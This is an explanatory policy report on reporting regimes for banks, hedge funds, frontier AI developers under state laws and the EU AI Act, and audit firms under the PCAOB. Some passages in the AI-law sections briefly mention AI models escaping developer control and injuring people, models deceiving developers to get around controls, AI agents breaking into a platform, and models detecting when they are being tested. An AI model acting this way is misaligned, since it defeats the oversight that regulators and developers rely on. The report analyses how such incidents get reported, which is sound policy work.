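In the decade before the 2006 draft, fines on US banks increased and banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the theory, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, especially after the attacks of September 2001. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most of the countries it compared, but not in the Netherlands.

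The best evidence against a general rule comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible. In the example, raising the fine from zero to $6,000 produces 1,080 useful reports, and the damage begins only at much higher fines. The Italian banks may not have reached that point.

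Lower fines would not remove most of the unread cash reports, because a bank must report any cash transaction above the threshold, however innocent it seems. Fear of penalties still leads to some of these reports. Banks may exempt certain low-risk business customers from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so, because claiming an exemption takes more work and carries more legal risk than filing.

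### What do market regulators do with their data?

The evidence that regulators use large-trader reports consists mostly of examples. The CFTC, the futures regulator, uses its daily position reports to enforce limits on the size of positions and publishes weekly totals by type of trader. When oil prices rose sharply in 2008, a federal task force used the reports, which show who held which positions, to test whether speculators were responsible. It preliminarily found that speculators had not systematically driven the price changes.

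The SEC forecast that it would send each broker about 100 requests a year for large traders' records, but this is not evidence of what the agency learned from them. An evaluator would have to count the requests the SEC actually made and the investigations or market reconstructions they helped.

Regulators introduced Form PF, a confidential report by advisers to private funds, because they knew little about hedge funds' debts during the 2008 financial crisis. Advisers report a fund's size, borrowing, investments and lenders. SEC staff tell Congress each year how they use the form, including to prepare for inspections, and the Federal Reserve uses the data to track hedge funds' borrowing. These examples show that regulators use the form, but not how much worse supervision would be without it.

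Filing delays limit how useful Form PF is in a crisis. Large hedge fund advisers have up to 60 days after the end of a quarter to file, so regulators' latest data can be almost five months old by the time the next report arrives. Since December 2023, these advisers have also had to report certain emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours.

In February 2024, the SEC and the CFTC adopted a more detailed version of Form PF. Advisers were supposed to start using it on March 12, 2025, but the agencies postponed the date to June 2025, then October 2025, then October 2026 (Deloitte, *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*). On August 31, 2026, they postponed it again, to July 1, 2027, while they considered their April proposal to scale the form back (Latham & Watkins, *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for the 2024 Form PF*, 2026). Advisers keep filing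 the older version in the meantime.

The agencies proposed raising the lower threshold to $1 billion. That would exempt a significant share of filers, according to a report by the law firm Morgan Lewis described in Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027*. The hedge fund industry's trade association welcomed the delay to 2027. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, had objected to the 2025 postponement. She said the agency was buying time to write the changes "out of existence", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*.

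The agencies will have gone without the extra data for more than two years after they first expected it. The delays are weak evidence either way about whether the data would have been useful, because the SEC's leadership changed in 2025 and the new leaders were more concerned about the burden on funds.

### When did reports prove useful?

Bank reports helped most when they identified somebody precisely. About 94% of agencies in GAO's survey at least occasionally used the account numbers in cash reports. About 60% rarely or never used the customer's gender, and 75% rarely or never used the industry code. FinCEN had added both fields because it understood that investigators wanted them. Some reports combine so many transactions that investigators struggle to trace the money. One bank described reports that named more than 750 parties.

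The share of reports that agencies opened also varied by the type of business involved. In 2023, agencies other than the FBI opened 9.8% of recent cash reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. They opened fewer than 2% of the reports that involved grocery shops, restaurants or petrol stations. Officials at several agencies, including the IRS, told GAO they would support exempting more well-established businesses of this kind. Exemptions based on risk could remove many unread reports while keeping reports of small transactions by more suspicious customers, which a higher reporting threshold would lose.

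Reports are more likely to lead to new cases if somebody has the job of reading them. In each of the 94 federal court districts, a team from several law enforcement agencies meets regularly to review the reports and assign leads to agencies that can act on them. The IRS says these teams seized $385.4 million in assets between 2023 and 2025. Some of those seizures might have happened anyway.

Banks also need to know which reports helped. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that FinCEN could give banks little feedback because law enforcement agencies usually did not track which reports were useful. The IRS began a programme in March 2025 to tell banks what its investigators need. Without such feedback, a bank learns about its mistakes mainly from penalties for reports it failed to file, and in Takáts's model those penalties lead banks to over-report.

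Few agencies have kept the records needed for an evaluation. About 13% of those in GAO's survey tracked their use of cash reports, and of the 23 that explained how, only two recorded results such as convictions. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had to tell the Treasury each year what bank reports contribute to investigations, but its second report had no outcome figures for cash reports. Congress imposed this requirement 50 years after the Bank Secrecy Act, when hundreds of agencies already had their own databases and ways of working. Requiring investigators from the start to record what each report led to would have been far easier.

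## How do AI laws decide which developers must report more?

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a little of this record-keeping. Officials in each state must produce a yearly report on the safety incidents they have reviewed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The contents of those reports will depend largely on which developers and models the laws cover.

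### Compute, then revenue

New York and Illinois classify developers by the same two tests as California. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and if it also had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates, it is a "large frontier developer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these definitions as part of a common state model for regulating frontier AI.

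The computing threshold is older than any of the three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the one in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order that required developers of such models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold.

Revenue counts only once a developer has crossed the computing threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations is in neither tier. Above the threshold, revenue from any business counts, so a laboratory that belongs to a large retailer enters the higher tier even if it sells no AI. Higher revenue moves a developer up only in the next calendar year, so a start-up that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028.

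Summaries of New York's law are unreliable on who it covers because legislators replaced the first version. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, published before the final amendment, describes a frontier model as one that also cost more than $100 million in computing. It includes models made by "distillation", which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and puts the relevant level of harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test, does not mention distillation and sets the level at more than 50 people. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers also have duties.

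The missing wording on distillation could matter because a developer can use 3 × 10^26 operations to train one model, then train a second on the first one's answers. The second model can have many of the same abilities but take far less computation to train, so it may fall below the threshold.

### What each tier owes

California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays some duties by a year.

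| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short public report on each new model | All frontier developers | By release | By release | By release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
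| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in each model report | Large developers | By release | By release | By release |
| Public safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review | Yearly review | Yearly review, from 2028 |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
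| Independent audit | Large developers | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | Large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The incident deadlines differ by more than the table shows because they run from different events. Suppose a developer sees good evidence on March 1 that a model has escaped its control and injured someone, and confirms it on March 10. New York and Illinois count from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report would be due by March 4. California counts from "discovering" the incident, and the developer could argue that it did so only on March 10 and has until March 25.

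The requirement to report on internal use "every three months" leaves developers some leeway. A developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made of the risk, so a company that assesses less has less to report. In California, it can also choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to a change.

These summaries matter because a company must publish a report only when it deploys a model, that is, makes it available to others. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A large developer could therefore keep its most capable model for its own researchers, and the state would learn about it only through the confidential summaries. A smaller frontier developer that did the same would not have to report anything unless an incident occurred.

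The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks, but does not require them to have a framework until 2028. This gap should cause little trouble, since California already requires a framework.

### The closest thing to Form 13H

New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements are the nearest AI equivalents of the large-trader form. Both states require a large developer to list every name under which it does business, its head office, each office in the state and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. The threshold is 50% if the developer or its parent is publicly traded. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and would have to name far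 fewer owners if it goes public, though US securities law makes most owners of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares disclose their stakes separately.

Under both statutes, the statement mostly gives officials the developer's contact details and the names of its owners. Neither statute requires it to list the developer's models, the computing power behind them or the customers who use them, although both let the agency ask for more. Large traders also disclose little on Form 13H, but brokers' records supply the missing detail. AI developers receive no identification number like a large trader's, and cloud providers don't have to tag their records with one.

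The AI statements are less secret than Form 13H because both states must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a journalist or competitor can notice that a company is missing. Each developer's share of a state's administrative costs could be substantial because so few developers file. If an office cost $10 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million.

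New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it, according to The Paypers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has told large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and set quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use.

New York is still hiring staff to review developers' reports. Its new AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the safety frameworks. This could ease the shortage of technical expertise that Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to face.

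The specific penalty for not filing is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false, plus any unpaid share of costs. Illinois charges the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of a day's penalty about every second.

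New York's attorney general could probably seek more, since the law's main penalty clause covers a large developer's failure to transmit any required document. But even a $1 million penalty would equal only about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The ban on operating without a statement is the greater threat if the state is willing to enforce it, but a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how New York would act against a company that failed to register. The daily penalty is also poorly drafted, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, and neither state's law defines that term.

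### How the European Union sorts models

The European Union's AI Act classifies models instead of companies. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Revenue is not part of the test, so a company with 30 employees that trains one such model has broadly the same duties as Google.

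The process has several steps:

1. The provider estimates its training computation. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell providers to do this before a large training run begins.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
3. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Act treats this as exceptional, and the Commission can reject the argument.
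4. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. A provider that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

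Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum is $900 million, or 300 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

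The EU's approach covers more models, and it is easier to correct because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But it makes no allowance for a small developer's resources when deciding which models to include. The states make that allowance, but only after applying a threshold ten times as high.

### Most Claude models fell below the line

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some were well below the threshold.

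The figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The state laws also count this later training, so the models did not fall below the line merely because Anthropic left it out.

In March 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reported Anthropic's statement that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10^26 computing operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That put the model below the threshold in California's law. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but better algorithms let the company improve many of its models without crossing the threshold, which few people would have predicted when California was writing the law.

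A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a company with Anthropic's revenue counts as a large one. But most of the duties apply only to the models above the threshold. A developer must publish reports when it releases a "frontier model", summarise its internal use of "frontier models" and report incidents that involve them.

A developer with $10 billion in revenue might have one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and nine trained with 5 × 10^25 each. It would have to register in New York and publish a safety framework, but the framework would have to cover only the largest model. If the developer lost control of one of the other nine and that model killed someone, these laws wouldn't require the developer to report it. California and Illinois "encourage" a report, while New York's law doesn't mention voluntary reporting.

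California's one exception is its whistleblower protections, which refer to "foundation models", a broader term with no computing threshold. An employee responsible for safety at the developer in the example could warn the attorney general about a serious danger from one of the nine smaller models, and the company could not lawfully punish them. Illinois defines catastrophic risk to cover only frontier models, so an employee there would have a weaker claim.

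Anthropic itself is probably covered. Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", so the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. New York also expects Anthropic to register. The gap is therefore widest for a company that never trains a model above the threshold. If all ten models in the example had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have no duties under any of the three laws, however capable those models were.

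McCandlish argued that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish said the threshold had left that incident outside the rules.

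The computing threshold may not be the only reason a cyberattack by a model goes unreported. Under all three laws, such an attack generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lowering the threshold would not make a break-in reportable if it caused modest damage and involved no such deception. Legislators who want to hear about near misses would also have to widen the definition of an incident.

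### How good a proxy is compute?

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The AGORA text of the law requires it to consider whether developers can work out their status before training a model, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard to verify. Laboratories normally keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. An official who relied on outside estimates might have put several Claude models in the wrong tier.

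The harder problem is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Hypothetically, if the operations needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. If a legislature responded by lowering the threshold to 10^25, the new threshold would cover models of that capability for only a little longer.

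If the required operations fall by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for *t* years of progress, where:

*t* = log 10 / log *r*

This is about 2.1 years with *r* = 3 and about 1.4 years with *r* = 5. A single correction therefore goes out of date quickly, which is a good argument for California's annual review. However, the reviewers can only make recommendations, which have no effect unless the legislature acts on them.

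Compute can still be useful for a reporting threshold, which only has to pick out developers that deserve a closer look, not rank models by danger. Companies that spend heavily on computing are more likely to deserve that scrutiny. McCandlish also still considers computing power an important foundation of AI development. The evidence counts against using 10^26 operations as the only test of which developers must report more, and more strongly against using it to decide which of a covered company's models matter.

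### Would another test work better?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 FLOP and combining it with a test of the developer's size. The developer would need either $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion in research spending. Four invented developers show how this differs from existing law:

| Largest model, in operations | Revenue, all from AI | Research spending | State laws | EU presumption | Anthropic's proposal |
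|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $5 billion | Higher tier | Covered | Covered |
| 6 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $3 billion | Lower tier | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The proposal closes two gaps in the state laws. It includes the efficient developer in the second row, and it treats the well-funded laboratory in the third row as a large developer despite its few sales. It leaves out the small developer in the fourth row, which the EU includes.

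McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate only competitors. However, Anthropic already has to do much of what the state laws require, so extending the same procedures to more of its models might be a relatively small burden.

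Research spending would be a good second test because a laboratory can't build advanced models without it. For a company that already sells its models, the result may be the same as with a revenue test. The results differ mainly for well-funded laboratories with few sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $1.16 billion. For the first half of 2026, the spending estimate is $5.93 billion, or about $1 billion a month.

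It is hard to decide what counts as research. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how much it uses for training, research and serving customers. The classification makes no difference for a company that spends $1 billion a month, but one that spends close to $1 billion a year could stay below the threshold by classifying more of its computing as serving customers, much as some French firms reported fewer employees than they had.

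Testing what a model can do would come closer to measuring the danger. Officials could require reports about any model that helps a novice carry out a cyberattack. But nobody can run such a test before the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the tester tries. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Some models now detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Capability tests are better for deciding what a developer already covered by the rules must report than for deciding which developers to cover.

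OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, as the basis for an industry-wide speed limit. It records how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan replied that developers can make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, without changing this number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

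| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Loss still carries some information, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But a loss threshold would share the main weakness of a compute threshold, and developers could also avoid reporting by doing less initial training and more reinforcement learning. The state laws count the computing power used for both. Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

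Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold, which prevents developers from designing models to stay just below it. But a developer also cannot tell whether its model meets the threshold unless officials share the number or contact it directly, so the test works much like designation. Independent researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or has become outdated. A secret threshold may be tolerable for a programme that concerns a few companies in regular contact with the government, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company that failed to report.

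### What would Congress use?

Federal bills also use the states' threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, so a start-up above the threshold would have the same duties as the largest company. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about their systems and take part in its evaluation programme before deployment, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

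The bill would therefore miss the same Claude models as the state laws, but it would regulate the models it did cover much more strictly. As of early December 2026, neither this bill nor the other frontier AI proposals before Congress had become law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

All three states have prepared for a federal system. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, though New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole law, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

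## What must the auditors of large companies tell regulators?

Illinois wants outside auditors to check whether AI developers comply with its law. But auditors can be careless or go easy on the clients who pay them. Financial regulators have long faced this problem, and the firms that audit US public companies must now report to regulators themselves and undergo regular inspections.

### Why auditors have duties of their own

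A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Shareholders and lenders depend on that opinion because they can't see the company's books. But the company hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who challenges a doubtful figure risks losing the client at once. Letting the figure pass may not hurt the auditor for years, if ever.

US law has required independent audits of public companies since the 1930s, but until 2002 no independent body oversaw the auditors. *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB's Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives* (2026) calls this a structural problem that the failures of Enron and WorldCom exposed. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* cites critics who said the local offices of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had become so independent that the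 right accounting answer did not always prevail, even when people at the firm knew it.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and disciplines those that break the rules. Public companies and brokers fund it through a fee. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget.

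### What do audit firms file?

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a US public company or a broker. So must a firm that does a substantial part of somebody else's audit, such as a foreign firm that checks a large subsidiary. Registration therefore works as a licence. Firms then file several forms, most of which the public can read:

| Form | When the firm files it | Main contents |
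|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | Before it starts this work | Its application, including its quality-control policies |
| Form 2 | Every year | Each client for which it issued an audit report, and the share of its fees from different services |
| Form 3 | Within 30 days of certain events | The event, such as the withdrawal of an audit report |
| Form AP | Normally within 35 days of the audit report's first appearance in an SEC filing | The lead partner's name, and other firms that took part |

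Form AP makes a named person answerable for each audit. According to the PCAOB's *Firm Reporting* (2024), people searched the database of these forms more than 333,000 times in 2023. These searches are good evidence that people want the information, though partners may be no more careful than before.

Because every registered firm must file Form 2, the board can see which firms have not filed. By August 2024, 80 firms had filed no annual report and paid no fee for two years, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB amends rules on deregistering audit firms*. Some were one-person firms whose owner had died. The board changed its rules that November so that it could remove firms that miss both the report and the fee for two years.

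### Why the inspection tier counts clients

Each year, the PCAOB inspects every firm that regularly audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects firms that audit 100 or fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random, and the firm has no say in the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. The board publishes a report on the serious deficiencies it finds. Firms have a good reason to fix problems in their quality-control systems, because the board keeps its criticisms of those systems secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

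The number of clients is a proxy for how many people rely on the firm. A large firm's bad habits can also affect hundreds of audits, because its staff share methods and training. The number is easy to check because every public company files its audit report with the SEC, so a firm can't hide clients the way some French employers hid workers.

But the tier doesn't depend on the clients' size. Suppose one firm audits 120 companies worth $50 million each, and another audits 60 companies worth $5 billion each. Investors have $6 billion at stake in the first firm's clients and $300 billion in the second's, yet only the first firm faces an inspection every year. A threshold based on the clients' total market value would better reflect how much investors could lose, although firms could then change tiers whenever share prices moved.

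Some firms may also avoid the higher tier. Oliver reports in *How PCAOB inspections favor big accounting firms and burden smaller ones* that Christina Ho, who served on the board until January 2026, said some mid-sized firms were trying to get below 100 clients. Ho thought the inspections burdened these firms disproportionately. Inspectors examine about 10% of their audits, and probably a smaller share at each of the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Ho's is one person's account, but researchers could test it by checking whether unusually many firms have just under 100 clients. If firms do shed clients to avoid yearly inspections, some of those clients will probably end up with auditors that the board inspects less often.

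### When must an auditor report its own client?

The forms describe the audit firm. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, can require an auditor to report a client to the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) sets out the process:

1. The auditor learns that the company has, or may have, done something illegal. It tells the appropriate managers as soon as possible and makes sure that the board of directors or its audit committee knows.
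2. The auditor decides whether the act has a material effect on the accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. It also decides whether senior management has failed to put things right, and whether that failure would make it resign or depart from its standard audit report. If the answer to all of these is yes, it reports its conclusions directly to the board.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
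4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign instead of continuing the audit, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should therefore hear from the company by the end of Tuesday or from the auditor by the end of Wednesday. The SEC keeps the notices confidential, as it does its investigative records. The statute protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports and lets the SEC fine auditors who fail to send them.

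Such notices are very rare. The SEC received six in the rule's first four years and 29 by May 2003. Over the first 29 years, it received about five a year, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"*. The SEC let its official approval to collect the notices lapse in 2021 because federal paperwork rules did not require approval for fewer than ten reports a year. It later asked to renew the approval in case the number rose.

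The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, told GAO that the most likely explanation was that managers or directors usually deal with an illegal act once they learn of it. The SEC points to the rule's high threshold, since all the conditions in the second step must hold. It also believes the rule gives auditors leverage over managers. If so, the threat of a notice may mostly influence managers in cases where no notice is sent.

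A more worrying explanation is that auditors miss crimes or find reasons not to report them. The auditor itself judges whether an act is probably illegal, whether it is material and whether the company has done enough about it. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) found that the SEC had identified seven more cases in which someone might have needed to file a notice. The SEC decided that four involved no apparent illegal act of the relevant kind, but the other three became enforcement cases. If all three needed a notice, a third of the notices known to be due by then were missing.

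The SEC has ways to look for missing notices. For example, companies must tell the SEC when they change auditors and disclose certain disputes with the old one. The SEC received about 2,800 of these filings in fiscal year 2002. By May 2003, it had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report under Section 10A. Five auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

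The SEC receives few of these notices, but they get far more attention than bank reports. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one. Of the first 29, eight led to action against the company, ten were still under investigation in 2003, and the SEC closed 11 without formal action, in some cases because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business. A narrow trigger suits a regulator that wants to act on every report, but auditors won't tell it about serious problems that don't meet all the conditions.

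### What does the European Union require?

EU Regulation 537/2014 covers the auditors of banks, insurers and companies listed on the EU's regulated markets. Article 7, which resembles Section 10A, requires an auditor who suspects fraud or another irregularity to tell the company and invite it to investigate. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authorities.

Article 12 goes further. The auditor must promptly tell the company's supervisor about anything that may amount to a material breach of the rules governing its business, threaten its survival, or lead the auditor to refuse or qualify its opinion. The auditor doesn't have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. If a bank's auditor discovered in March that the bank might run out of cash by June, although nobody had broken the law, Article 12 would require a report but Section 10A would not. An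 auditor who reports in good faith does not breach its duty of confidentiality to the client.

Under Article 13, these auditors must also publish a transparency report every year. It covers the firm's ownership, governance and international network, how it sets its partners' pay, and how much of its revenue comes from audits and from other work. It must list the banks, insurers and listed companies that the firm audited. Readers can use the revenue figures to see whether a firm depends heavily on selling other services, which might make it reluctant to upset clients.

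Many US firms publish similar reports voluntarily, but the PCAOB found that the information was inconsistent between firms and from year to year at the same firm. Of 50 audit regulators that answered an international survey, 36 had transparency reporting in their countries, and 27 of those countries made it compulsory.

The EU also has inspection tiers, but bases them on the size of an auditor's clients. Regulators must inspect an auditor of these companies at least every three years, or every six if it audits only small and medium-sized ones. This avoids the problem of the firm with 60 enormous clients, but the EU doesn't automatically require yearly inspections of firms with many clients.

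### Did oversight make audits better?

PCAOB oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on when the company's financial year ended, who its auditor was and when inspectors reached that auditor. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences to separate the effect of oversight from other changes at the time. It measured how strongly share prices reacted to news about earnings. If investors trust a company's figures more, the same surprise should move the price further. For example, profits 10% above expectations might raise the price by 2% before oversight and 2.5% afterwards.

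Those figures are invented, but Gipper and colleagues did find stronger reactions once oversight began. The staggered dates make this more convincing than a comparison of the years before and after 2002. However, the study measures investors' trust in the accounts, which could have risen without the accounts becoming more accurate.

Other research compares the two inspection tiers. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that, among small and midsize audit firms, the clients of firms inspected every year had significantly better audits and paid higher fees. The firms inspected every year have more than 100 clients and might have done better work anyway, so the study also matched similar companies and examined firms that moved from the lower tier to the higher one. *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation*, which covers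 US companies from 1999 to 2012, also found that inspections had more positive effects when they were annual. It measured audit quality by "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, which is only an indirect sign of a bad audit.

These studies support more frequent inspections, but they don't show that 100 clients is the right threshold or that the improvement was worth the higher fees. There is also evidence that inspecting small firms is useful. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to offer them at a discount. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* examined how this discount related to inspection findings and concluded that the reports gave investors meaningful information, particularly about the clients of smaller auditors in the three-year tier. Investors probably know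 less about these auditors, so exempting them altogether would remove some of the most useful reports.

The board's figures have recently improved so much that they are hard to interpret. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. For the Big Four together, the share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

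Chance is a poor explanation for the Big Four's drop from 2024 to 2025. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, such a drop would happen about once in 14,000 times if nothing had changed, by the blog's calculation. But the calculation assumes that inspectors choose comparable audits each year. The board picks many audits deliberately, so a change in its choices could lower the rate without any improvement in the firms' work.

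The blog suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but says this is speculation. Its evidence is that the final reports for the Big Four were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. The law keeps the drafts secret, and nobody outside can tell whether the fall reflects better audits, easier selections or more lenient officials. A regulator's count of faults is therefore weak evidence about auditors when the regulator itself is changing. A better check would be how often companies later have to correct accounts that their auditors had approved.

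### The 2024 rules and the board's position in 2026

In November 2024, the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made its reporting system more clearly tiered. All firms would have reported fees in dollars instead of percentages and given more detail about their leadership and networks. They would have had five business days to report a significant cyberattack. Firms with more than 100 public-company clients would have had 14 days to tell the PCAOB confidentially about events that threatened their ability to carry out audits, such as a severe shortage of money. The largest of these firms would also have submitted confidential financial statements.

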